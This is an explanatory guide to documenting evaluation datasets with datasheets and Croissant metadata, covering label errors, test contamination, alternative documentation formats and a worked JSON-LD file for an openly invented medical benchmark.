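# Documenting evaluation datasets for release: datasheets and Croissant metadata with Responsible AI fields

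## Why evaluation datasets are documented

An evaluation dataset is data released for testing or comparing AI systems rather than training them. Researchers who release one increasingly describe it in two documents. A datasheet answers, in prose, a standard set of questions about why and how they made the dataset and how others should use it. A Croissant file holds much of the same information in a form software can read, including Responsible AI (RAI) fields for matters such as intended uses and biases.

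Most people who use an evaluation dataset had no part in making it. They can read every question and answer and still not know whom the questions represent, how the makers decided on the answers, or what they could conclude about a system from a high score.

### What a user cannot see in the files

In this fictional example, a research team releases 1,200 medical questions to test whether chatbots give safe advice. All the numbers in this table are also invented.

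| Property | Invented medical benchmark |
|---|---|
| Languages | 400 questions each in English, Spanish and Swahili |
| Origin of the questions | 750 newly written; 300 adapted from an existing dataset licensed for non-commercial use; 150 drafted by a language model and then edited |
| Splits | 100 development questions, 1,100 test questions |
| Raters | 12 clinicians, four per language; all four Spanish-language raters trained in Spain |
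| Ratings of the reference answers | three per question, 3,600 in all |

A record is a question and its associated data. A label is information that people or software attach to a record. Here the labels are the reference answers, which represent safe advice, and the clinicians' ratings of those answers. A split is a part of the dataset reserved for one purpose. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lists training, validation and test as the usual splits. The invented dataset has no training split because nobody should train on it. Users try out prompts and scoring code on the 100 development questions and report results on the other 1,100.

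An evaluation dataset becomes a benchmark when it is combined with a rule for scoring a chatbot's replies. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, describes a benchmark as a standardised, reusable setup that researchers share as a point of comparison. Metadata is structured information about the dataset, such as its licence or languages, that the makers keep separate from the questions.

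Someone who downloads only the questions and answers can see that they are in three languages, but not that one question in eight began as language model output, that a quarter of the questions carry a restriction on commercial use, or where the raters trained. The raters' training can matter a good deal. For example, safe advice often includes an emergency number, which is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico. If a health service in Mexico uses the Spanish-language questions, an answer approved by a clinician from Madrid could contain the wrong number for its patients.

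A dataset with no errors can still mislead users about what its scores mean. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the real-world ability its makers say it measures. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve language models on 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks, once with the usual answer choices and once without them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model did worse without the choices. The two models built for medicine dropped the most, by about 40 and 38 percentage points. A separate model graded the free-text answers, and a human expert who checked 50 of the grades agreed with 49. Some of the drop may come from questions that make little sense without their options, so the lower score is not a pure measure of medical knowledge either. But a user who sees only the 82.3% score cannot tell that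 the models were given answer choices, which patients do not provide when they ask a chatbot a question.

### Why test data needs particular care

A mistake in an evaluation dataset affects the score of every system tested on it. One example is MedCalc-Bench, a public benchmark in which models compute clinical risk scores from patient notes. Its makers used GPT-4 to extract values from each note and scripts to calculate the final score from them. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had a newer model recompute each of the 1,047 test answers five times without seeing the originals. They generally kept a new answer only if at least four runs agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the original labels were probably wrong or impossible to work out from the note. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, for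 example, counted the same value twice.

Physicians then reviewed 50 of the most disputed cases. They agreed with the original label in 10 and with the recomputed one in 37. When Ye and colleagues graded leading models against the original labels, the models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower than against the recomputed ones. The exact size of that gap is uncertain, since a model produced most of the recomputed labels too and the physicians saw only a small, deliberately contentious sample, but there is little doubt that the original labels made the scores too low.

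The MedCalc-Bench release included the extracted values and a description of the scoring logic along with the answers, so the auditors could trace individual errors to their cause. This documentation made the errors much easier to explain, although it did not prevent them. Similarly, a user who knows which 150 questions in the invented benchmark were drafted by a model can check those first.

Adapted questions carry a related risk, because they can repeat errors in their source. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that errors from well-known datasets, including the mathematics set GSM8K, reappear unchanged in benchmarks built from them. For *Medmarks* (2026), physicians read samples from four widely used medical question sets and found questions that depend on a missing photograph, heart tracing or summary. If the invented team names the source of its 300 adapted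 questions, a user can look up errors already reported in that source.

It is less settled how much such flaws change the way systems compare, as opposed to their scores. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites a 2021 study of ten popular benchmarks, which found that even a small share of wrong labels could substantially distort the ranking of models. Later studies found smaller effects. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), corrected labels raised the best of 103 image-recognition models from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the old and new rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, meaning that roughly one pair of models in twenty changed order. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared ten language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks with and without the badly written questions, and no model moved more than two places. Bad labels therefore matter less for choosing between two models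 than for judging whether a model is good enough to use at all, which is what people usually need to know when a model gives medical advice.

Publishing a test creates a further problem, because its questions and answers can end up in the data on which developers train their next models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the exam in advance. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which researchers trained dozens of models on text containing different numbers of copies of a mathematics test.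 Scores on the test rose with the number of copies.

A leaked test can still have some value. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the answer choices alone. This suggests that the models had seen the questions before, though they could also have guessed them from the choices. The models were 7.4 points more accurate on the multiple-choice questions they could reconstruct, but most of their correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct.

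Rankings also change less than one might expect when models have trained on test questions. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) used results from models that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models gained about 19 percentage points on the original wording relative to paraphrases of the same questions. Among 47 publicly released models, however, the rankings on original and paraphrased questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. Contamination does not change the order if all the models have seen the questions to a similar degree, but it can when only one has. On GSM8K, one of the deliberately trained models dropped 17 places when paraphrases replaced the original questions. The public models in the study are also several generations old (Llama 2 and Llama 3, for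 example), so the result may not hold for current ones.

This is a reason to record the origin of every question in the invented benchmark. The 300 adapted questions have been in circulation as long as their source, unlike the 750 new ones. A user who can separate the two groups can compare a model's scores on them for signs of exposure, although a difference in difficulty could also affect the scores.

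### What documentation does for creators and users

Datasheets originated in electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a document that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed the same for machine learning datasets. A datasheet is meant to prompt dataset creators to reflect on their assumptions and on possible harms, and to give dataset users ("consumers" in the paper) the information they need to choose a suitable dataset and avoid accidentally misusing it.

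Creators benefit more from a datasheet if they consider its questions early. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading all of them before collecting any data, when plans can still change. Had the invented team thought about its raters then, it might have recruited a clinician who trained in Mexico or Peru. Now that it has collected 3,600 ratings, filling that gap would take much more work than disclosing it. Gebru and colleagues also opposed automating datasheets, because a datasheet is partly meant to make creators think about their dataset.

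They also acknowledged that datasheets have limits. Creators cannot foresee every misuse. Writing a datasheet takes time, and an honest answer may expose an organisation to legal risk. A datasheet does not prove that a dataset contains what its creators say it contains, or that the dataset has construct validity, though it may include enough detail for a reader to notice that validity is missing. Much of a datasheet's value to users therefore depends on how candid the creators are.

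Conference reviewers need documentation because they have to judge a dataset before anyone has worked with it. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) complained in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that reviewers had no standard, reliable way to do this. For 2026, NeurIPS also expects authors to explain which claims about AI systems their dataset can support, under what assumptions, and within what limits.

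### Prose for people, fields for software

A datasheet suits a person who has time to read about a single dataset, but it is poorly suited to a search engine. In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier forms of documentation rely on natural language, lack a common structure and do not connect to the tools that machine-learning researchers use. Croissant addresses this with a separate layer of metadata. In *Croissant*, Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) explain that creators can add this layer to an existing dataset without altering the data files.

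In the invented case, a language field with the values English, Spanish and Swahili would let a program pick the dataset out of thousands when someone searches for medical questions in Swahili. Another field could hold the number of ratings per question, which is three. A person has to judge whether it matters that the Spanish-language raters all trained in Spain, and this takes a sentence or two to explain. Software can process the RAI fields only in part. It can find the field for biases and check that it is not empty, but people have to write and read the text. According to the hosting guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), the main hosting platforms generate only the core fields of a Croissant file, and authors have to add the RAI fields themselves.

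Both kinds of document are fairly new. Gebru and colleagues posted a first draft of their proposal for datasheets on 23 March 2018 and published the final version in 2021. The consortium MLCommons launched Croissant on 6 March 2024, according to *Developments of the Croissant Machine Learning* (2025) by DANS, a Dutch data archive that took part in the work. The RAI extension followed the same year. NeurIPS encouraged authors to supply Croissant files in 2024 and required them for dataset papers in 2025, when its datasets track received 1,995 submissions by NeurIPS's own count.

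MLCommons published version 1.1 of Croissant on 29 January 2026, with better support for recording provenance, meaning where data came from, what happened to it and who was responsible. A few months later, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that dataset submissions must also include a minimal set of Responsible AI fields, in the hope of reducing misuse and misleading conclusions.

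MLCommons (2026) reported that 700,000 datasets had Croissant metadata by February 2026, up from the more than 400,000 that Akhtar and colleagues counted two years earlier. Platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate the core of these files automatically, so the total gives little indication of how many creators have written anything about biases or intended uses.

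## Answering the questions in a datasheet

In the final version of their datasheet proposal, Gebru and colleagues ask fifty questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset, from the reasons for making it to its upkeep after release. Each group also ends with an invitation to add comments. Nine of the questions apply only to data that relates to people, which includes any text that a person wrote. The invented medical benchmark therefore falls into this category even if none of its questions describes a real patient.

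### The seven groups of questions

In the motivation section, creators explain why they made the dataset, who they are, on whose behalf they worked and who funded it. They name the funder to expose any funding interests. For instance, a reader of the invented benchmark's datasheet would want to know if a company that sells a medical chatbot had funded the benchmark.

Composition is the largest group, with fifteen questions. Creators describe what a record is, how many there are, what each contains and whether anything is missing. If the dataset is a sample of something larger, they explain whether it is representative and how they checked. They also list the recommended splits, known errors and duplicates, confidential or distressing material, and any outside resources that could change or disappear. Users need this information to decide whether the dataset suits their task. Three of the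 questions apply only to data about people. They cover subgroups, such as those defined by age or gender, and their shares of the data; whether individuals can be identified, including by combining the dataset with other data; and sensitive details such as health or religion. Some answers also help establish whether the dataset complies with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

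To answer the collection questions, creators state whether they observed the data directly, received it from people or inferred it from other data. In the last two cases, they should explain how they verified it. They also describe their tools, their sampling method, the period of collection, any ethics review, and who did the work and what they were paid. With this information, other researchers could build a similar dataset without access to the original. For data about people, creators answer five more questions: whether they collected it directly from those people, notified them, obtained their consent, gave them a way to withdraw it, and analysed how the dataset might affect them. If they notified people or asked for consent, they should reproduce the exact wording.

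Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling can make data unsuitable for some purposes. If creators reduce a text to an unordered list of its words, nobody can use it to study word order. Creators therefore describe what they did and state whether they kept the raw data and whether their software is available. In the invented case, the team would explain how it edited the 150 questions drafted by a language model. If it also released the unedited drafts, users could see how much the editors had changed.

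In the uses section, creators list the tasks the dataset has already been used for, others it could be used for, and those it should not be used for. They also describe anything in its composition or collection that could lead to unfair treatment or other harm, and what a user could do about it.

The distribution questions cover who will receive the dataset, when, how and under what licence. Creators also report any export controls and any third-party restrictions on the data, such as the non-commercial licence on the 300 adapted questions.

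The maintenance questions cover who hosts the dataset, how to contact them, where they list errors, whether they will update it, and what happens to older versions. If the invented team corrects 20 reference answers in its evaluation dataset, scores from before and after the correction are no longer comparable, so users need to know which version they have. Only one maintenance question, about limits on how long the creators may keep the data, is specific to data about people.

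### When to answer, and who should do it

Gebru and colleagues want creators to read the questions early, but creators answer them in stages. They answer the composition and collection questions once collection is complete, the preprocessing questions after cleaning and labelling, and the distribution and maintenance questions before release. Some answers are hard to recover later. For example, McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) point out in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* that asking raters for personal details may require prior approval from an ethics board.

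A dataset's creators normally write its datasheet, but one person may not know all the answers. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) divides dataset documentation into five documents, modelled on those used in software engineering: a requirements specification, a design document, a diary of how the team carried out the design, a testing report and a maintenance plan. Each document has its own contributors. For instance, the people who create and label the data contribute to the diary, while testers who look for unforeseen problems contribute to the testing report. This is a lot of paperwork for a small academic team, but the diary is useful on its own because it records the reasons for decisions, which the team may otherwise forget within a year.

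An outsider can also help with the answers. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes a 2020 workshop where 38 language researchers from 16 countries documented 29 datasets. For each dataset, one participant wrote the answers while another, as interviewer, asked about anything vague or redundant. The organisers concluded that an outsider's questions draw out a useful level of detail. They did not compare the results with documents that people had written alone, so this is an impression from practice. It is plausible, though, because the invented team might never think to mention where its Spanish-language raters trained until someone asked.

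McMillan-Major and colleagues share Gebru and colleagues' worry that automation would let creators avoid thinking about their answers, and add that it tends to distance the writer from the data. The argument is convincing for questions about reasons, risks and unsuitable uses, but much weaker for counts. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) observe in *Data Cards* that software can produce statistical summaries more accurately than people can, and a team loses no insight if a script counts its 1,200 questions. Using a language model to draft the other answers is more contentious.

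### How trials changed the questions

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions over about two years. They first answered them for two well-known datasets and found gaps, repetition and unclear wording. Then they gave the questions to product teams at two large US technology companies, helped some of them write datasheets, and saw where the questions failed. Dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers commented on the public draft, and a group of lawyers reviewed it.

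The product teams prompted the largest changes. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations. According to the January 2020 version by Gebru and colleagues, teams were likely to avoid that section but were more willing to deal with the same matters in the sections on collection or distribution. Gebru and colleagues therefore removed the separate section. They also added the section on uses and reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

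The lawyers objected to questions that asked whether a dataset complied with regulations, since answering them requires a legal judgement. Gebru and colleagues replaced them with factual questions. For instance, creators describe how they asked for consent and quote the wording, instead of having to declare that the procedure was lawful. A reader with legal training can then judge whether it was.

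Gebru and colleagues based these changes on observing a few teams, and they give no figures for how much the answers improved. The changes only partly discourage one-word answers, because many of the final questions still begin with "Is there" or "Are there" and require a description only "if so", which lets a creator simply write "no".

### The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild

One of the two test cases was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs released in 2007 by researchers mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The main task is deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Gebru and colleagues, who had not made the dataset, assembled the datasheet's answers from the dataset's website and published papers. They included this datasheet in the January 2020 version of their paper, but the final version has only the one for the other test case,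 a set of film reviews.

For Labeled Faces in the Wild, the most important answer was to the question about subgroups. About 77.5% of the people in the dataset are male and 83.5% are White, and only 1.57% are 20 or younger. With so few young people in the dataset, a system could score very well on it and still be poor at recognising children. These figures weren't available when the dataset was released. They come from a later study in which crowdworkers estimated the age, gender and race of the people in the photographs.

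The collection and preprocessing answers help explain what is in the dataset. The creators started from photographs in online news articles, so the people are those whom journalists chose to cover. Software then located the faces, but it was bad at finding faces in profile, so the dataset has few side views. The names came from captions, so a wrong caption could produce a wrong label. The subjects did not consent to the use of their photographs, and nobody explicitly told them they were in a dataset.

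Other answers are weaker. The answer on ethics review is only "Unknown". The question on sensitive data specifically mentions race, but the answer is that the dataset contains nothing confidential because everything came from news stories. That does not address the question, and a table in the same datasheet breaks the people down by race. Under uses, Gebru and colleagues put the risk of harm at "minimal" because the photographs were already public, but in the next answer they advise against high-stakes uses such as law enforcement. The number of people is also given as 5,749 in the text and 5,649 in a table, an error that generating both figures with a script would have prevented. The text must be right, since 1,680 people with several photographs and 4,069 with one add up to 5,749.

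Gebru and colleagues wrote the questions, and they chose this dataset partly because its creators had documented it unusually well. Their example shows that answering the questions can reveal facts that change how one interprets a score, but also that a response can leave its question unanswered.

### Weak and strong answers

The table gives two possible answers to each of four composition and collection questions for the invented medical benchmark. The answers, including the rate of pay, are also invented.

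| Question, in short | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dataset a sample, and is it representative? | It is a broad sample of common medical questions. | We chose the 1,200 questions ourselves, so they are not a random sample of what patients ask. Each language has 400 because we wanted groups of equal size. We have not compared our topics with those of real patients. |
| Are there errors or sources of noise? | None known. | We have not checked the 300 adapted questions against errors already reported in their source. The 150 questions drafted by a language model may contain mistakes that our editors missed. |
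| How did you acquire the data? | Experts wrote the questions with the help of existing resources and AI tools. | We wrote 750 questions, adapted 300 from an existing dataset (name, version and link) and edited 150 drafts by a language model (name, version and prompt). A field in each record gives its origin. |
| Who took part, and what did you pay them? | Qualified clinicians, who received fair pay. | Twelve clinicians, four per language, rated the reference answers for $70 an hour. Three rated each question. All four Spanish-language raters trained in Spain, so some advice, such as which emergency number to call, may be wrong for Latin America. |

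Every weak answer could be true. "None known", for example, is true of any dataset that nobody has checked. The strong answers are more useful because readers can act on them. They could leave out the 150 model-drafted questions to see whether a chatbot's score changes, or have a Mexican clinician review the Spanish-language answers before relying on them. The strong answers also disclose what the team has not done, which is uncomfortable to write but keeps users from assuming that the work was done.

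With only four raters per language, giving each one's age, gender and hospital could identify them. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend describing raters as a group, and giving ranges when the group is small. Naming the country where all four trained is informative without singling anyone out.

### Other formats and when to use them

Datasheets are long and assume an expert reader. Several other formats are shorter, more specialised or easier to read, and most can supplement a datasheet rather than replace it.

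Data statements are for language data. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman introduced them in 2018, inspired by how medical and social researchers describe the participants in a study. The current version, by McMillan-Major and Bender, has 17 elements. One covers the varieties of each language, which creators identify with a standard code such as en-US and then describe in words. Another covers the people who labelled the data, including their first languages and relevant training. This is an advantage over the datasheet, which includes a question about who collected the data but none specifically about those people's backgrounds. A team that wrote only a datasheet for the invented benchmark could answer every question without mentioning Spain. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding Bender and Friedman's questions to a datasheet when the data is linguistic, and that is probably the best solution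 for a multilingual benchmark. McMillan-Major and Bender would also have the team publish the document in Spanish and Swahili as well as English.

A dataset nutrition label summarises a dataset for someone who has little time. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) proposed the idea, modelled on food labels, so that people could check a dataset's "ingredients" before training a model on it. People who worked with data told the project that one fixed label could not suit every use, and that they looked for problems relevant to their own plans. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, therefore describe an interactive version. A user picks an intended use and sees only the warnings that apply to it, with colours to show whether there is a known remedy. A further page gives fuller answers to questions taken largely from datasheets. The label works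 well for choosing among datasets if its makers anticipated the intended use. If they did not, a user may see no warning and wrongly conclude that there is no problem.

Data Cards are for organisations where engineers, lawyers and product managers all have to read the same document. Pushkarna and colleagues developed them at Google while working with 12 teams on 22 cards. The template covers 31 themes, with questions at three levels of detail. For sensitive personal attributes, for example, a creator ticks which ones the dataset contains, states whether the team collected each one deliberately, then explains why it is there and how that might affect use. A manager can stop after the first answer, while an engineer reads all three. The tick-box answers were the easiest to give but the least useful. Teams found the explanations hardest to write because they had to put into words what they had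 only known implicitly.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan et al., 2022) sets out 25 questions for documenting the work of people who label or rate data. They cover the instructions, the choice of annotators, the platform and pay, the analysis of disagreement, and what happens after release. The questions were written with online crowdworkers in mind, but most apply equally to 12 clinicians. One is how the individual ratings relate to the final labels. If two of three clinicians consider an answer safe, a majority vote hides the third's objection, which in medicine may be the most valuable of the three ratings. Such questions are needed even when the annotators are experts. The paper cites a study in which medical experts were more likely than laypeople to report that a text expressed a medical relationship when it did not, because they already knew the relationship to be true. CrowdWorkSheets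 are worth completing when labels depend on judgement, but add little when a script computes them.

A dataset card is the first page visitors see for a dataset on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* describes it as a text file with a block of metadata at the top, where creators enter the licence, language, size and tags that help people find the dataset. Below that, they can write what they like, though Hugging Face encourages them to discuss possible biases. Since anyone who publishes on the platform can have a card, it makes sense to use it as a summary and link to the full datasheet.

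A reasonable package for the invented benchmark would be a datasheet with added questions on language varieties, raters and disagreement, plus a dataset card that summarises the datasheet. If the team also filled in all five alternatives, it would answer many of the same questions several times, and the answers could contradict each other whenever the team updated one document and forgot another.

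### Objections to datasheets

The most practical objection to datasheets is the time they take. Gebru and colleagues agree, but argue that a datasheet also saves time by sparing creators from answering the same enquiries one by one, and that the benefits to the field outweigh the work. They have not measured the benefits or the work. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed the literature and found that effort is an important reason why practitioners, especially those who are not machine-learning experts, do not adopt documentation standards. Teams can reduce the work by recording decisions as they make them, so that they do not have to reconstruct them later. In the January 2020 version of their paper, Gebru and colleagues expected that creators would probably write datasheets only if the task fitted into their existing routines, even if that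 sometimes meant documenting less.

There is also no fixed standard for a complete datasheet. Creators may adapt the questions and skip any that do not apply. Gebru and colleagues argue that no single list suits every field and organisation, and they did not want the questions to become a checklist. They also consider a partial datasheet better than none. But a reader cannot tell whether creators left out an answer because the question was irrelevant, because they did not know, or because they preferred not to say. Pushkarna and colleagues, for example, saw teams at Google write "N/A" when they were unsure. Some teams also copied a finished card from a similar dataset and carried over its errors.

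There are two partial remedies. Creators can state what they do not know, as McMillan-Major and Bender advise. Organisations can have someone judge the quality of the answers instead of counting them. Pushkarna and colleagues asked reviewers unfamiliar with a dataset to rate its card from "poor" to "outstanding" on five aspects, such as how well it helped them decide on suitable uses, and to give evidence for each rating. Reviewers found it easier to give specific advice this way than with open comments.

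Someone can answer all fifty questions and still leave out something important. Appel notes that datasheets do not cover security and proposes a section on it. The omissions are more obvious for evaluation datasets. No question deals directly with how to score a system's replies or whether the test questions were already on the internet before release. The invented team would have to cover both under "any other comments" or add its own questions.

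Datasheets are hard for software to search, but Gebru and colleagues never intended them to replace formal schemes for classifying datasets. McMillan-Major and colleagues defend prose, arguing that documents designed for automatic processing would be harder for people to read. They see structured metadata as a complement that helps people find a dataset, while the prose helps them understand it. They make an exception for standard language codes, which would let software list which languages existing datasets cover and which they neglect, without making the rest of the document harder to read.

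## Building a Croissant file

A Croissant file is a text file that accompanies and describes a dataset, usually without containing its data. Akhtar and colleagues divide the file's content into four layers: information about the dataset as a whole, the files that hold the data, the structure inside those files, and the meaning of each part for machine learning. A team can write the file in that order.

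### JSON-LD and schema.org

JSON is a common text format for structured data. Each entry pairs a name with a value, as in `"name": "invented-medical-benchmark"`. Curly brackets enclose the entries that describe one thing, and square brackets enclose lists. JSON doesn't define what the names mean, so if one team writes "author", another "creator" and a third "made_by", a program can't recognize that they mean the same thing.

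In JSON-LD (the "LD" stands for "linked data"), each name points to a shared definition. A block at the top of the file, called the context, maps names such as `creator` to the addresses of their published definitions, where programs can look them up. If two files map `creator` to the same address, it has the same meaning in both.

Many of the definitions in a Croissant file come from schema.org, a vocabulary for describing the content of web pages. Jain and colleagues describe schema.org as a de facto standard that helps search engines find structured content. Google Dataset Search lets people limit their results to datasets with Croissant metadata. According to MLCommons, a team that hosts its own dataset has to embed the JSON-LD in the dataset's web page, because search engines look for the metadata there.

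Croissant extends schema.org with terms for files, records and columns. Schema.org alone treats every download as a version of the whole dataset, so it cannot properly represent a dataset with questions in one file and ratings in another.

### Describing the dataset

The example below is a short Croissant file for the invented benchmark. It has four parts, which form one valid JSON document when joined in order. The addresses, date and checksum are also invented.

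```json
{
  "@context": {
    "@language": "en",
    "cr": "http://mlcommons.org/croissant/",
    "dct": "http://purl.org/dc/terms/",
    "sc": "http://schema.org/",
    "@vocab": "http://schema.org/",
    "conformsTo": "dct:conformsTo",
    "recordSet": "cr:recordSet",
    "field": "cr:field",
    "key": "cr:key",
    "dataType": { "@id": "cr:dataType", "@type": "@vocab" },
    "data": { "@id": "cr:data", "@type": "@json" },
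    "source": "cr:source",
    "fileObject": "cr:fileObject",
    "extract": "cr:extract",
    "column": "cr:column",
    "references": "cr:references"
  },
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "conformsTo": "http://mlcommons.org/croissant/1.1",
  "name": "invented-medical-benchmark",
  "description": "1,200 questions that test whether chatbots give safe medical advice.",
  "url": "https://example.org/benchmark",
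  "license": "https://example.org/benchmark/terms",
  "creator": { "@type": "sc:Organization", "name": "Invented Research Team" },
  "datePublished": "2026-12-01",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "inLanguage": ["en", "es", "sw"],
```

The lines inside `@context` connect names to definitions. `@language` sets the language of the descriptions, and `@vocab` makes schema.org the default source for any name without its own entry. `sc`, `cr` and `dct` abbreviate the addresses of schema.org, Croissant and Dublin Core, an older vocabulary for describing documents. The remaining lines let the team write shorter names, such as `field` instead of `cr:field`. Two of them also specify that software should treat the value of `dataType` as a term rather than plain text and leave the contents of `data` unchanged.

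Few people need to write this block themselves, because MLCommons provides a full version in an appendix to the specification. Anyone who pastes it in should delete the comma after the last entry, because JSON does not allow one there.

The other lines describe the dataset. `@type` identifies it as a dataset, and `conformsTo` gives the version of Croissant that the file follows. `name`, `description` and `url` give its name, a summary and its web page address. `license` links to the terms of use. MLCommons recommends linking to a well-known licence, but the invented team links to a page of its own because a restriction applies only to the 300 adapted questions. `creator` gives the organisation that made the dataset, `datePublished` gives the release date, and `version` distinguishes this release from later ones. `inLanguage` contains the standard codes for English, Spanish and Swahili.

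### Describing the files

```json
  "distribution": [
    {
      "@type": "cr:FileObject",
      "@id": "questions.csv",
      "contentUrl": "https://example.org/benchmark/questions.csv",
      "encodingFormat": "text/csv",
      "sha256": "3f9a1c0e7b52d8463f1e9ac07d25b8e46a0c9f13e57b2d8840f6a1c3957e2bd0"
    }
  ],
```

`distribution` lists the dataset's files, here only one, and `cr:FileObject` marks it as a single file. The rest of the Croissant file can refer to it by its `@id`, so each `@id` must be unique. `contentUrl` is the download address, `encodingFormat` is the file type (here a table saved as text), and `sha256` is a checksum computed from the file's content.

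Listing every file in a dataset of thousands of images would be impractical, so a `FileSet` covers them all with a pattern. Suppose the invented team had stored each clinician's ratings in a separate file and put the 12 files in an archive. It would describe the archive as a `FileObject` and the ratings as a `FileSet`, with `containedIn` pointing to the archive and `includes` set to `ratings/*.csv`, where the asterisk stands for any name. The team could use an `excludes` pattern to leave out a file from a trial round.

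### Describing the records

```json
  "recordSet": [
    {
      "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
      "@id": "questions",
      "field": [
        {
          "@type": "cr:Field",
          "@id": "questions/question",
          "dataType": "sc:Text",
          "source": {
            "fileObject": { "@id": "questions.csv" },
            "extract": { "column": "question" }
          }
        },
        {
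          "@type": "cr:Field",
          "@id": "questions/reference_answer",
          "dataType": ["sc:Text", "cr:Label"],
          "source": {
            "fileObject": { "@id": "questions.csv" },
            "extract": { "column": "reference_answer" }
          }
        },
        {
          "@type": "cr:Field",
          "@id": "questions/split",
          "dataType": "sc:Text",
          "source": {
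            "fileObject": { "@id": "questions.csv" },
            "extract": { "column": "split" }
          },
          "references": { "@id": "splits/name" }
        }
      ]
    },
```

`recordSet` is a list of `cr:RecordSet` objects, each describing a group of records with the same structure, such as the rows of a table. Each `cr:Field` in a record set's `field` list describes one column. "Field" has a narrower meaning here than in "RAI fields", which describe the whole dataset. MLCommons recommends starting a column's `@id` with that of its record set, as in `questions/split`, so that two record sets can have columns with the same name. `dataType` gives the kind of content, such as `sc:Text` for ordinary text. Under `source`, `fileObject` refers back to `questions.csv` and `extract` picks out a column by its heading. A full version would also describe the columns for each question's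 language and origin.

With this information, a program can load the questions without anyone writing code for this table. MLCommons also intends every tool that supports Croissant to interpret the data the same way, which would remove one possible reason for two laboratories to get different scores from the same chatbot.

A `references` line can connect tables. If the team described its 3,600 ratings in another record set, it could use this line to link each rating to its question, and users could load the ratings and questions together.

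### Marking splits and labels

Two lines in the part above have a meaning specific to machine learning. `cr:Label` marks the reference answer as a label. Without it, a program could not tell which column to show to the chatbot and which to keep for scoring. In the description of the `split` column, the `references` line points to a list of splits, which is the last part of the file:

```json
    {
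      "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
      "@id": "splits",
      "dataType": "cr:Split",
      "key": { "@id": "splits/name" },
      "field": [
        { "@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "splits/name", "dataType": "sc:Text" },
        { "@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "splits/url", "dataType": "cr:Split" }
      ],
      "data": [
        { "splits/name": "development", "splits/url": "cr:ValidationSplit" },
        { "splits/name": "test", "splits/url": "cr:TestSplit" }
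      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

This record set is small enough that its content is in the Croissant file itself, under `data`. `cr:Split` marks it as a list of splits, and `key` names the column that identifies each row. The two fields hold the team's own name for a split and a standard term for its purpose. The team's names must match the values in the `split` column of `questions.csv`. The standard terms are useful because some teams call a split "dev" that others call "validation". MLCommons has no standard term for a development split, so the invented team uses the closest, `cr:ValidationSplit`. The last two brackets close the list of record sets and the file.

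The example does not include the size of each split, but software can count the 100 development and 1,100 test rows. Software can also load one split alone, so users can try prompts without opening the test questions. If the team stored the splits in separate files, users could do this without downloading the test questions. MLCommons describes these machine-learning terms as experimental, so the details may change.

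NeurIPS provides an online validator that checks whether a file is valid JSON, follows Croissant's structure and includes RAI fields. It also tries to load some records. The example should pass the first two checks, but it would fail as a submission because it has no RAI fields yet and its addresses are invented, so there are no records to load.

### Required fields

Version 1.1 of the MLCommons Croissant specification requires ten dataset-level fields. NeurIPS presents its own table of required core fields as the standard Croissant requirements, but the two lists differ.

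| Field | Content | MLCommons, version 1.1 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@context` | Links from names to definitions | Required | Required |
| `@type` | The type "dataset" | Required | Required |
| `conformsTo` | Version of Croissant | Required | Required |
| `name` | Name of the dataset | Required | Required |
| `url` | Address of its web page | Required | Required |
| `license` | Licence | Required | Required |
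| `distribution` | Files | Required | Required |
| `description` | Summary | Required | Not listed |
| `creator` | People or organisations that made it | Required | Not listed |
| `datePublished` | Date of publication | Required | Not listed |
| `recordSet` | Structure of the records | Not listed as required | Required |

NeurIPS does not explain the omissions, but it claims to follow the specification, so they are more likely an oversight than an exemption. A Croissant file with only the fields on the NeurIPS list could leave out who made the dataset and when. If the file had only the fields on MLCommons' list, a program could download `questions.csv` but would have no description of its columns. It is safest to fill in all eleven fields, as the example does.

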